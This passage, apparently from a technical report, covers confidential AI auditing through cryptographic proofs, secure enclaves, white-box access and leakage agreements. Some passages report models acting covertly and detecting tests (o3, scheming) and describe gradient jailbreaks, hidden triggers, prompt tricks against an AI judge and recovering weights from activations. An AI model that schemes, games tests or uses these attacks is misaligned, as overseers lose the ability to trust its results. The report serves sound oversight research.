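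They should also consider how long each secret must be kept. A developer can store the auditor's ciphertexts and decrypt them years later if someone finds a good enough attack and builds the machine to run it. Instructions for a weapon would still matter by then, though a leaked benchmark may not. The graders' masked total avoided this weakness because it was secure against unlimited computing power. Some protocols with three or more servers are also secure in this way, as long as most of the servers are honest.

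### Proofs that the developer writes

A zero-knowledge proof, by contrast, shows that the result is correct but usually doesn't hide the test. *zkComposer* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which the server runs the query and returns the answer with a proof. The developer therefore sees every prompt. In the ideal functionality, L_D contains the whole test, so an auditor who wants to use the prompts again can't keep them secret for reuse.

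Such proofs suit an auditor who can draw fresh prompts after the developer has committed to its model. If the proof also covers the scoring function, the developer can prove only the total score, so the auditor doesn't have to see the answers.

Proving time has fallen quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for one run of Llama 2 7B. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proves a 4,096-token sequence from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with more than four times as many parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. A similar proof for each of 1,000 prompts would take about 26 hours and cost about $64, at the 6.4 cents per sequence that Solberg calculates.

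Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the numbers inside the computation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model's weights. Sable is therefore useful for open models but not for the developer in a confidential audit.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which hides the weights. According to Solberg, FlashProve proves runs of Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters and uses 16 billion of them for each token, at about 111 tokens per second on one GPU. At that speed, proving 1,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each would take about two and a half hours. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times, relative to running the model without a proof.

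By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the one the model would rank highest after the preceding text. An optional setting covers every token of a stored answer but applies a looser test. Neither setting checks the random choices that most chatbots make between likely tokens. An answer that someone has cut short still passes, so if a model gives a polite refusal followed by dangerous instructions, a developer could hand over the refusal alone with a valid proof. To prevent this, the audit's rules would have to require proof that the model had finished its answer.

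Both systems also prove statements about a modified model, because a proof needs exact whole-number arithmetic and ordinary models use rounded decimals whose last digits vary from run to run. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Modified versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of their originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. That may be close enough for a general benchmark, but on a safety test, a model scoring near the pass mark could get a different result. The simplest remedy is for the developer to sell the whole-number version, so that the proof applies to the product.

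An auditor who accepts one of these proofs must trust that the underlying cryptography is sound and that the software has no serious mistakes. Anthropic's team proved FlashProve's protocol correct in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, but only tested the programs that implement it. The developer must track its use of the system, because FlashProve's commitment to the weights can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a follow-up design, removes this limit by using fresh randomness in each proof to mask every number that depends on the weights.

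### What an enclave's signature certifies

A secure enclave runs the original model at almost full speed and can hide both the weights and the prompts, but the parties have to trust the hardware. The manufacturer burns a secret into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from it. The manufacturer then publishes certificates for the matching public keys. The chip also encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key that it creates at the start and destroys at the end, so someone who removes the memory and reads it finds only ciphertext.

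Before sending anything, each party has to find out what the enclave is running. Trask and colleagues describe roughly the following procedure for their double-blind evaluations.

1. Each layer of software, from the firmware up to the application, computes a hash of the next layer before handing control to it. These hashes are called measurements.
2. The enclave creates a fresh pair of encryption keys. The chip signs a report that contains the measurements and the new public key.
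3. Each party checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. It also checks that the report contains a random number that it has just sent, since otherwise someone could replay an old report.
4. Each party compares the measurements with the ones it expects. If they all match, it encrypts its secrets for the enclave and sends them.

The fourth step works only if the parties know which software produces which measurement. Software makers can make this possible with reproducible builds, which ensure that anyone who compiles the public source code gets the same file and therefore the same hash. Without reproducible builds, an auditor can tell that the enclave runs the same program as yesterday but not what that program does. The lowest layers come from the chip maker and are closed source, so the parties still have to trust the manufacturer for those.

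*Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors* (Pass, Shi and Tramèr, 2017) models such chips in the simulation framework as a trusted party that all protocols share. The trusted party runs whatever program a user installs and signs the output together with the program's identity. Two parties who both have such a chip can compute functions together securely even while other protocols are running, but if only one has a chip, they can't do so in general without a further set-up assumption.

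The obstacle is that a simulator without a chip can't forge the signature. Anyone can check the signature, so it gives the other party lasting evidence that the chip's owner took part. That evidence would be an unwanted leak in many settings, but most auditors would be glad to have it.

### Paying for the enclave

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built an enclave system that lets customers check that the model they are using is the one that was audited. One enclave hashes the model, the audit code and the test data, runs the test, and publishes a signed statement linking the hashes to the result. A customer can later use the model inside another enclave, which first checks that the model's hash matches the audited one.

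Their prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud, because the enclaves they used couldn't access GPUs.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Four cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| GPU, no enclave, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 |

Schnabl and colleagues write that their system costs 2.2 times as much as running the model on ordinary processors and 21.7 times as much as running it on a GPU. The first ratio agrees with their prices, but the second compares ordinary processors without an enclave to the GPU. The enclave itself costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of the extra cost comes from renting a larger machine and doing without a GPU rather than from secrecy, since the enclave slowed the model by only about 10%.

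Even so, 1,000 answers of 500 tokens would cost $29 and take about three days. NVIDIA's newer H100 GPU avoids most of this delay because it can work inside an enclave. Rajore and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 1% for Llama 2 7B on that chip, and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites benchmarks in which enclaves add less than 7% overhead. No other method that hides both secrets can run a large language model nearly as efficiently.

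The compression raises the same problem as the approximations in MPC. A developer can have an enclave compress the model and sign a statement that the small version came from the large one, but the signature doesn't show that the two behave alike. Schnabl and colleagues treat an audit of the small version as a valid approximation for the large one. But on a general knowledge test, the compressed model in the enclave got 51.4% of the answers right and the uncompressed one 58.9%, although part of the difference came from other settings.

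### From GPT-2 to Gemini

In 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran the first trial of an H100 enclave for an evaluation across two organisations. It worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the UK AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial. Anthropic contributed GPT-2, an old public model, as a stand-in for a secret one, and the institute contributed five rows from a public set of biology questions.

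The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest proposing, reading and approving the code. The evaluator could see the model's architecture. Anthropic could also read the institute's evaluation code, as Beers and Toner (2025) report in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*. The trial showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and run it in an enclave, but it couldn't show that either would trust an enclave with something valuable.

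The 2026 pilot did put real secrets at risk. Google supplied the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model. AVERI, the auditing institute, supplied prompts from AILuminate's reserve set, which no model had processed before. The prompts covered hazards such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The test ran on a single H100 in Google's cloud. Intel's enclave technology encrypted the machine's main memory, and OpenMined's PySyft software handled the submission and approval of code.

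Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own secret prompts, meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither institute could see the weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses.

### The pilot beside the ideal functionality

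The AVERI test differs in several places from the eight-step program for the example audit.

| Step of the program | What happened in the pilot |
|---|---|
| 1. Receive the model, its code and its settings | Google sent the weights into the enclave. Some of its code remained closed to inspection. |
| 2. Receive the prompts and a scoring function | AVERI sent encrypted prompts. Its staff did the scoring, so no scoring function replaced their judgement. |
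| 3. Check the scoring function against a list | The procedure required both sides to approve the code before it ran. |
| 4. Run the model and mark each answer | The enclave ran the model. AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and marked them by hand. |
| 5. Hand over the listed leaks | Trask and colleagues define no leakage function. |
| 6. Add up the marks | This was left to AVERI. |
| 7. Give the auditor the result | AVERI received every answer in full. |
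| 8. Give the developer the result | Google received no answers. Whichever party hosted the enclave could switch it off. |

The biggest difference in what the auditor learned is at steps 4 and 7, where AVERI received full answers instead of one bit. Google may well have been comfortable with this because any customer can collect answers from a public model, but a developer testing an unreleased model might not be.

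The missing leakage function makes it harder to say what the pilot guaranteed. A cloud operator can usually observe how long a machine runs and how much data goes in and out. If those observations reveal the number of prompts or the lengths of the answers, a full specification would list that information under L_D.

The measurements also don't identify the model by themselves, because they cover the software up to the application and the weights are loaded afterwards. The design of Schnabl and colleagues therefore hashes the weights inside the enclave and includes the hash in the signed statement.

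AVERI had to rely heavily on Google. An enclave's users have to trust that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer won't collude against them, and in the pilot the cloud provider was also the developer. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. The operating system's source code was public, but outsiders couldn't rebuild the exact files because the build process used private signing keys. Trask and colleagues disclose Google's role in attestation and the obstacle to rebuilding the files, along with the closed code, and plan to work on them.

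So the pilot gave auditors limited reassurance about deliberate cheating by Google, but much more about accidents. With an ordinary API, the prompts can end up in a training set if somebody forgets to switch off a log. In the pilot, they should have stayed secret unless the closed code sent them out, the attestation was false or someone broke into the hardware. That is a real improvement for a benchmark that loses its value through carelessness more often than through espionage.

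An independent cloud provider and an outside attestation service would remove much of the dependence on Google with little loss of speed, but the closed code would be harder to remove.

Model size is another obstacle. One H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 40 billion parameters at 16 bits each, so the largest models need many chips. Beers and Toner wrote after the 2024 trial that scaling up would take engineering work but that the foundational research problems had been solved. The trial's own report, however, warned that the timing of messages between GPUs in a cluster could leak information about a model, and that researchers still had to address this.

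### When the hardware leaks

A proof about an enclave usually assumes that the chip reveals nothing except its outputs. But real chips have side channels, which are physical effects such as running time, power draw and patterns of memory use that someone can use to infer secrets without breaking any encryption. Designers can add these effects to the view in a simulation proof, but listing all of them is hard.

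Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in commercial enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues cite three kinds: side channels, attacks in which the machine's operator interferes with a running enclave, and attacks that give the processor false information about where its data are in memory. Manufacturers can fix many of these flaws with new firmware. Attestation reports include the firmware version, so an auditor can refuse to use a machine that lacks the fix, but this helps only after someone has published the flaw.

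Someone with physical access to the machine can attack it in more ways. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* quotes NVIDIA's H100 documentation, which excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the protection the company promises. This matters most when the developer owns the data centre, as Google did. The auditor then has to rely on the developer's staff not to attempt such an attack, or on guards, cameras and inspections to stop them. A neutral data centre would serve both the auditor and the developer better.

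The consequences of a failure also differ between methods. If a side channel exposes the weights once, no later fix can make them secret again. If someone extracts a chip's signing key, they can sign reports for programs that never ran, and an auditor might send its prompts to an ordinary computer, believing it to be an enclave.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers. A false result is then harder to produce, because a cheater would have to break every chip whose signature the reader requires. But leaks become more likely, because every chip receives the weights and prompts, and breaking just one can expose them. An auditor worried mainly about a rigged score might therefore want several manufacturers, while a developer worried about theft would want only one.

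The parties could get some of the same benefit from one chip by having the enclave produce a zero-knowledge proof of the score. A broken enclave could still leak the secrets, but it couldn't make a failing model pass, because the proof's soundness doesn't depend on the hardware. At FlashProve's reported speed, the proofs for 1,000 prompts would add a few hours to the audit.

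## Evaluations that need model internals or human judgement

The audit with 1,000 secret prompts fits the security definition well because the auditor can write the whole test in advance. Many other tests can't be fully written in advance. A red-teamer, who tries to make a model misbehave, reads each answer before deciding what to try next. An interpretability researcher, who studies the calculations inside a model, may not know what to measure until some of the numbers look odd.

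### What questions alone miss

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need to see and change a model's internals. Testing a finite number of prompts can reveal a failure but, without further assumptions, can't rule out others. Access to the internals gives auditors better ways to search for failures.

An auditor with access to a model's gradients can calculate which small changes to a prompt make an unsafe answer more likely, instead of guessing. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from this technique. The attackers couldn't see inside either model, so they developed the attacks on open models and then tried them on the closed ones. An auditor can also change the activations, the numbers that pass through the model as it works. Some failures, such as hidden triggers planted during training, are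 easier to find this way than by searching for prompts that cause them.

Internal evidence can also support a stronger conclusion than prompting can. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. With prompts alone, the auditor can only collect examples in which the model doesn't adapt. But if no classifier can predict from the model's activations whether a user has claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model probably can't adapt to that information.

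Fine-tuning (training the model a little further) can uncover abilities that don't appear in its usual responses. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. A model that refuses every hazardous prompt may therefore still contain the knowledge needed to answer them, which matters if someone steals the weights or the developer lets customers fine-tune the model.

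More recent evidence concerns models that recognise tests. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13.2% of cases in one experiment, and in 24.2% after researchers removed the passages of its reasoning that mentioned a possible test. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An auditor who can only send prompts can't run this experiment, because it requires editing the model's reasoning. In Anthropic's Mythos Preview, tools that read activations detected unspoken awareness of being tested in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in only 0.8%. Apollo Research would benefit from better access, but the experiments show effects that someone reading only the answers would miss.

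Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that tests of the final version of a model won't be enough to detect scheming, in which the model secretly pursues aims of its own. It proposes that outsiders also examine intermediate versions, the rewards used in training, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

In 2021, however, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google's claim is reasonable for the example audit, since testing a thousand prompts measures the rate of unsafe answers directly and nobody can read that rate off the weights. It is much less convincing for hidden triggers or dormant abilities. The methods for studying a model's internals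 are also imperfect, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge, so deeper access doesn't guarantee a better audit.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a "solidified academic consensus" that deeper access allows more scrutiny. It also describes a gap between the secure infrastructure that is possible and what exists. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls outside access to model internals "currently highly limited".

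### A trusted party that answers requests

Cryptographers can use a reactive functionality, a trusted party that keeps a memory and answers a sequence of requests, to describe an audit that unfolds step by step. The disclosure budget for repeated audits used one to keep a running total. For an interactive audit, the functionality could run the following program.

1. The developer submits the model. The trusted party stores it and starts an empty log.
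2. The auditor sends a request, such as a prompt or a program to run on the activations.
3. The trusted party checks the request against a list of permitted types and against the limits on the number of requests and the size of the answers.
4. If the request passes, the trusted party carries it out, updates the log and gives the auditor the answer. It gives the developer whatever the leakage function allows.
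5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the auditor stops or reaches a limit.

In symbols, if sᵢ₋₁ is what the trusted party remembers before request qᵢ, it computes

(aᵢ, sᵢ) = F(sᵢ₋₁, qᵢ)

and gives the auditor the answer aᵢ. The starting memory s₀ contains the model. The auditor may choose qᵢ after seeing all the earlier answers.

The simulator must also work step by step, receiving each answer as it arrives and imitating the corresponding part of the auditor's view before it sees the next request. The definition is equally exact whether the auditor chooses requests during the audit or fixes them in advance.

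The developer, however, knows less when it signs the agreement. Before a fixed test, it can study the one function the trusted party will compute. If an auditor makes 50 requests and chooses each from 20 possibilities, there are about 10⁶⁵ possible audits, and the developer can't review them all. It can approve only the types of request, the size and precision of the answers, and the limits on the total. It then has to consider what the most revealing permitted sequence of requests would disclose, even if the auditor it has in mind would never choose it.

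Alternatively, the developer can approve each request as it comes. Beers and Toner report that in the 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, each party could approve or deny every computation. This gives the developer more control, but the developer also sees what the auditor asks after each answer and so learns the auditor's line of inquiry. Waiting for approval also takes time. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, an auditor who waited a day for each approval would complete only a few requests.

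Refusals also reveal information. If a developer approves every question about its training data except one, the auditor learns something about the answer to that question. The refusal may also prevent the auditor from finding a serious problem. Casper and colleagues suggest a process in which the developer can object to a request and someone else settles the dispute. The trusted party's log should at least record each refusal so the final report can mention it.

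### A benchmark, a red-teamer and a researcher

A fixed benchmark needs only one request, so the reactive program reduces to the ordinary one. Google DeepMind (2026) compared its double-blind pilot to an exam whose questions the candidates must not see beforehand. A function fixed in advance is enough for such an exam, but even the pilot relied on human judgement for grading.

A red-teamer needs many requests, each consisting of a prompt that may continue an earlier conversation. The specification can specify how long the prompts and answers may be, how many there are, and whether the developer's filters are on, but not which conversations will take place or what the red-teamer will conclude from them. A correct protocol guarantees only that the answers came from the submitted model, so readers of the report have to rely on the red-teamer's skill and honesty in noticing and reporting the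 important answer.

Secret prompts also make misuse harder to detect. Red-teamers often want a "helpful-only" version of the model, which doesn't refuse requests. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use it to prepare a cyberattack, and a developer that can't read the prompts would not notice. The trusted party could run a misuse detector on the conversations, but legitimate red-teaming looks a lot like misuse.

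The interpretability researcher poses the hardest problem for the developer. In a model with 80 layers and a width of 16,384, at 16 bits per number, one list of activations from each layer takes up about 2.6 megabytes per token. The half a million tokens in the example audit would produce 1.3 terabytes, more than six times the size of a model with 100 billion weights.

Activations can also reveal the weights. Suppose part of a layer multiplies two incoming numbers by two secret weights and adds the results. An auditor who sees the inputs 3 and 5 produce 2, and the inputs 1 and 2 produce 0, can solve two equations to find the weights, 4 and −2. Real layers have thousands of inputs and include steps that are harder to reverse, but wherever a layer computes a plain weighted sum, an auditor with enough pairs of inputs and outputs can work out the weights. Casper and colleagues warn that sharing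 the products of weights and activations may allow reconstruction of the weights, while sharing a small subset of the weights probably poses little risk. A rule that only forbids sharing weights would therefore block the safer disclosure while still allowing the more dangerous one.

The trusted party could keep the activations and return only the output of a probe, a small classifier that looks for a particular concept in them. This reveals much less, but a researcher who can run enough probes can still recover the activations. The simplest probe is a weighted sum of the activations. A researcher could give the seventh activation a weight of 1 and all the others a weight of 0, and the probe would return the seventh activation. With 16,384 such probes, one for each activation, the researcher would have every activation for that token and layer. The trusted party can slow this down by returning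 "yes" or "no" instead of an exact number, and can stop it by limiting the number of probes.

Some tests use the internals without showing them to anyone. The trusted party could run the auditor's prompts twice, once normally and once while suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested, and return the number of unsafe answers from each run. Anthropic has used this kind of suppression on two of its own models and found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. An auditor can write such a test in advance and receives only two numbers from it. But someone has to identify the right representation first, so the auditor must either trust the developer to do it or do it themselves, which probably requires exploring the model.

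Exploratory testing is hard to specify. Casper and colleagues describe a proposal in which auditors develop their tests on a mock model, much as the double-blind procedure allows. This works for tests that look for a known kind of problem, but a researcher looking for unexpected problems can't prepare for them on a mock model that may not have them.

### The glass-box design

Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box access" for an arrangement in which auditors can run any analysis on a model indirectly but can't copy its weights. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed a system on this principle. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) discussed the need for such access and the security problems. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, then proposed a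 "de facto glass-box" architecture.

The model runs in a secure enclave. The auditor uses an "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface", a standard set of commands that return analytical signals but not the raw weights. Anything that leaves the enclave must pass through a controlled exit, which the paper calls a "governed egress pipeline".

McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, list four things an auditor could do through the interface:

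- capture activations
- steer the model by changing its internal representations
- see which of the model's specialised parts, called experts, handle each token
- obtain input gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output

In the reactive program's terms, the interface is the list of permitted requests, and the exit enforces the limits on the answers. The parties can therefore use the ideal functionality to state what the design promises. "Without the raw weights" is a weaker promise than "without information about the weights", and how much weaker depends on how many signals the exit lets through.

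The threat model centres on extraction, in which the auditor uses permitted signals to rebuild the model or learn trade secrets. The exit is meant to bound that risk. The paper also describes three ways to deploy the system that distribute trust differently, in the hope that a developer who rejects one will accept another.

Any exit that lets useful signals out leaves some risk. Activations and gradients both depend on the weights, and a file that looks like a research finding may contain enough of either to reconstruct part of a layer. The auditor could also combine files from several sessions. The developer still has to trust the enclave's hardware and the interface's code, which is more complicated than code that only returns text. McCann-Sayles and Verma add that even the size of the weights or of the software that runs them can be highly sensitive. Trask and colleagues list hiding a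 model's architecture on clusters of many machines as a next step for their system.

Casper and colleagues argue that technical, physical and legal safeguards together can reduce the risk of leaks to a level comparable to that of common existing practices. This seems a fairer standard than zero leakage for a developer whose own employees can already study the model. But it applies to the whole arrangement and doesn't determine how many activations the exit should let through.

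### The cost of looking inside

Pour Demain measured how much an enclave slows down this kind of work. It ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs with vllm-lens, an interpretability tool from the UK AI Security Institute. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil supplied the enclave software, report an overhead of 33–38%. They list 33.4% for GLM-5.1, and the upper figure, 38.3%, appears to come from another model, whose times they give in full.

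| How the model ran | Time without an enclave | Time in an enclave | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| One instruction at a time | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| One instruction at a time, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

Most of the overhead arises because the computer's main processor has to send the GPU every instruction separately, and producing one token takes hundreds of instructions. Normally, the software records the whole sequence once and replays it with a single instruction per token. The interpretability tool switches this recording off because it attaches small pieces of code that copy out the activations as each layer runs, and a replayed recording would skip that code.

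The enclave encrypts traffic between the main processor and the GPU but hardly affects calculations on the GPU. With hundreds of separate instructions per token, the encryption delays add up. This happens even without the tool (second row), so copying the activations adds only a few percentage points. For GLM-5.1 running normally, the enclave added 6.7%, in line with the "5–7% extra inference time" in OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2026).

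The percentages compare each method with the same method outside an enclave, so they don't include the larger slowdown from the tool itself. In the table, the tool makes the model about 3.5 times slower even without an enclave. An auditor who uses both the tool and an enclave waits almost five times as long as someone running the model normally. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that a better version of the tool could slow down only the layers under study and replay the rest, but nobody had built it when they wrote. A fivefold slowdown is still acceptable for a few thousand prompts.

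So speed isn't the main obstacle. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes the underlying enclave technology as ready for production, but the instrumentation layer as a design that still has to be built and tested. Pour Demain has since shown that vllm-lens works inside an enclave and has demonstrated access controls. These tests don't measure how much of a secret model a determined auditor could rebuild from the permitted signals, which is what a developer most needs to know. In November 2026, OpenMined and Pour Demain were still proposing a European pilot.

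### An AI model as the trusted party

Some audit questions depend more on judgement than on access. An auditor might want to know whether a developer took reasonable steps after a warning sign in training. The evidence could include thousands of internal messages that the developer doesn't want to show anyone, and nobody can write a conventional program that checks whether the steps were reasonable.

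In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose using a capable AI model as the trusted party. They call this a Trusted Capable Model Environment. The parties agree on a model, a prompt, the form of the inputs and the permitted outputs. In one example, a regulator wants to check that a company stores its users' data safely. The model reads the company's code and databases and may answer only "YES" or "NO", so the regulator learns the verdict without seeing the code.

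The environment has to prevent the model from sending information out by any other route, and the model must be stateless, meaning that it retains nothing between tasks. Shumailov and colleagues suggest resetting it after each computation. They wrote in 2025 that GPUs such as NVIDIA's H100 had no mechanism to guarantee this, so operators might have to switch the machines off and on.

The parties can apply the security definition to this arrangement in two ways, and neither gives them everything they want. They can define the function as "run this model with this prompt on these files". That function is exact, and an enclave or a cryptographic protocol can compute it. But if the developer hides a sentence in its files that tricks the model into answering "NO", then "NO" is the correct output. They can also define the function as "decide whether the company stores its data safely". This is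 what the regulator wants to know, but no one can prove that a model computes it, because nobody can write down the right answer for every possible set of files.

Shumailov and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on a problem with a precise answer. They gave it a thousand small random networks, each with a colouring, and asked whether any two connected points had the same colour. It was right only 35% of the time. When it approved a colouring, it was correct in 83% of cases, but it approved only 14% of the valid ones. The model is long outdated, so these figures are a poor guide to current models. A lasting difference from cryptography is that a model's reliability can only be measured by experiment, and the developer's real files may differ from the test cases.

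A model's answers can also leak secrets. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He built what they describe as the first working version of the idea and found that putting a model in an enclave wasn't enough, because other parties could get it to reveal private inputs. They trained the model to resist such attempts and added a monitor that rewrites suspicious answers. In their experiments, leakage became negligible, even when attackers knew the defences, and performance on other tasks fell by less than six percentage points. These results are good evidence about the attacks they tested, but a simulation proof would also cover untested ones.

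Proponents accept that their guarantees are weaker. Shumailov and colleagues call them "heuristic" and think this is partly unavoidable, because people can't translate an imprecise question into a mathematical function. They regard ordinary secure computation as the better choice for small, well-defined tasks, and recommend the method for tasks that cryptography can't handle. For those tasks, the realistic alternatives are a human intermediary or no audit.

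One objection to using a model as the trusted intermediary is that it merely replaces one trusted party with another. Proponents reply that the model requires a different kind of trust. A human intermediary has to stay honest and discreet for years, while the model only has to be capable and run under constraints that the parties can check. This reply is good on secrecy, because if a separate program allows only "YES" or "NO" out of the enclave, even a badly behaved model can disclose no more than one bit. It is weaker on correctness, because the same restriction does not prevent a wrong verdict and makes one harder to detect.

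Choosing between an open and a secret model also involves a trade-off. Both parties can inspect an open model, but Shumailov and colleagues note that an adversary can then search for deceptive inputs on its own copy before the audit. A secret model makes this search harder, but the parties have less reason to trust it. One remedy is to let either party appeal by submitting further evidence or a narrower question, and to log every attempt so that nobody can secretly retry until the verdict changes.

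Finally, Shumailov and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. In the colouring test, the model often wrote a correct program for checking the answer even when it couldn't check the answer itself. The parties could have a model draft the audit function, review the draft themselves, and run it as ordinary code. This restores an exact specification for any question that can be specified exactly.

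### What an auditor remembers

Operators can erase a model after an audit, but human auditors remember what they saw. A red-teamer who spends a month with a secret model learns which arguments overcome its refusals, and an interpretability researcher learns which analyses worked. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can use it but can't fully write it down. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several AI companies could inadvertently pass it on.

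The security definition doesn't prevent an auditor from passing one developer's secret to another, because it doesn't restrict what the auditor later does with the permitted answers. In the next client's audit, the auditor's memories count as auxiliary information, so that audit can be perfectly secure too. The auditor may still reveal the first developer's secret to the second in a conversation outside both protocols, which neither transcript would include.

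An auditor can reveal a secret without stating it. Suppose one developer has found that an unusual way of ordering its training data makes its models much better at programming. An auditor who knows this may later audit a competitor and ask, in good faith, whether it has tried changing the order of its data. The question alone could save the competitor months of experiments.

Casper and colleagues recommend secure rooms at the developer's offices for auditors who need full access, and cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 expert inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. A guarded room can keep an inspector from carrying out a disk, but safeguards for files don't work well for what people remember. Charnock and colleagues also mention giving each person only the information their role requires, which limits what any one auditor can remember. But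 an interpretability researcher often needs to see how several parts of a model fit together.

Preventing all transfer of know-how would also make audits worse. A red-teamer who discovers that a certain kind of role-play defeats one company's safeguards will try it on the next company's model, and the public benefits if the second company fixes the same flaw. Neither the auditor nor the developer can cleanly separate this general skill from the first company's secrets.

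Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may spread more tacit knowledge than auditors do, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another. They give no figures, but a developer already accepts a similar risk when it lets researchers leave for a competitor under a non-disclosure agreement.

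## Leakage specifications in audit agreements and law

Most confidential audits depend on a non-disclosure agreement, which limits what the auditor may repeat. A leakage statement would list everything the developer and the auditor may each learn during the audit, and forbid either from learning anything else, except what it could work out from its own list and what it already knew. It would state the ideal functionality for the audit in words that a manager or a judge can understand.

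It is hard to tell how close current contracts come to this. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that developers who grant deeper access usually do so under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms are rarely public.

### What existing instruments can express

A non-disclosure agreement usually defines confidential information broadly without specifying which parts of it the auditor was supposed to receive. If an auditor calculates the model's width from token scores, it has to keep the number confidential, but the agreement may not settle whether the calculation was allowed. Access levels such as "black-box" are closer to a leakage specification because they identify the parts of the model that the auditor can reach.

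In May 2026 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published a more detailed scheme by Hurel and colleagues. Their Access–Risk Matrix has a row for each kind of access, such as sending prompts or reading the model's internals, and a column for each security risk. A risk is "high" if an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" if the access helps significantly, and "low" if it contributes only a little or indirectly. Reading the internals, for example, rates "high" for model theft and "medium" for capability reconstruction. Hurel and colleagues developed the matrix through workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and they call the ratings indicative. Google supported the project.

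The matrix can help a developer decide where it needs protection, but it is too coarse to describe what an audit discloses. All model outputs share one row, rated "medium" for model theft, whether the auditor receives full answers or the score of every possible token.

The matrix also covers only risks to the developer. Hurel and colleagues recommend, among other safeguards, that the developer review the pattern of the auditor's queries, but this review could expose a secret test. A leakage statement would have to list the review as a disclosure to the developer, and the auditor could then refuse the review.

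*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes five properties that a flow of information may need.

- Input privacy: others can use the information in a computation without seeing it.
- Output privacy: the recipient can't work backwards from the result to the inputs.
- Input verification: the recipient can check that the inputs come from a source it trusts.
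- Output verification: the recipient can check that the computation was done properly.
- Flow governance: the people with a legitimate say over the information can be sure that its use stays within the agreed rules.

This checklist covers matters that the simulation-based definition leaves out, such as whether the developer has submitted the right model. But it doesn't set numerical limits, so the parties still have to decide how much inference "output privacy" allows.

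| Instrument | What it can express | Who can check it | What it leaves vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-disclosure agreement | What the auditor may not repeat, and to whom | A court, if someone discovers a breach | What the auditor may learn |
| Access levels | Which parts of the model the auditor can reach | The auditor, by using the access | What the auditor can infer, and what the developer sees of the test |
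| Access–Risk Matrix | Which kinds of access increase which risks | Security experts, using research and reported incidents | How much a particular output discloses |
| Structured transparency | Which properties the flow of information should have | Depends on the technology behind each property | How much may leak before a property fails |
| Leakage statement | What each side may learn, item by item and in total | Both parties and outside experts, using proofs and logs | Whether the permitted items are harmless |

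### A leakage statement for the example audit

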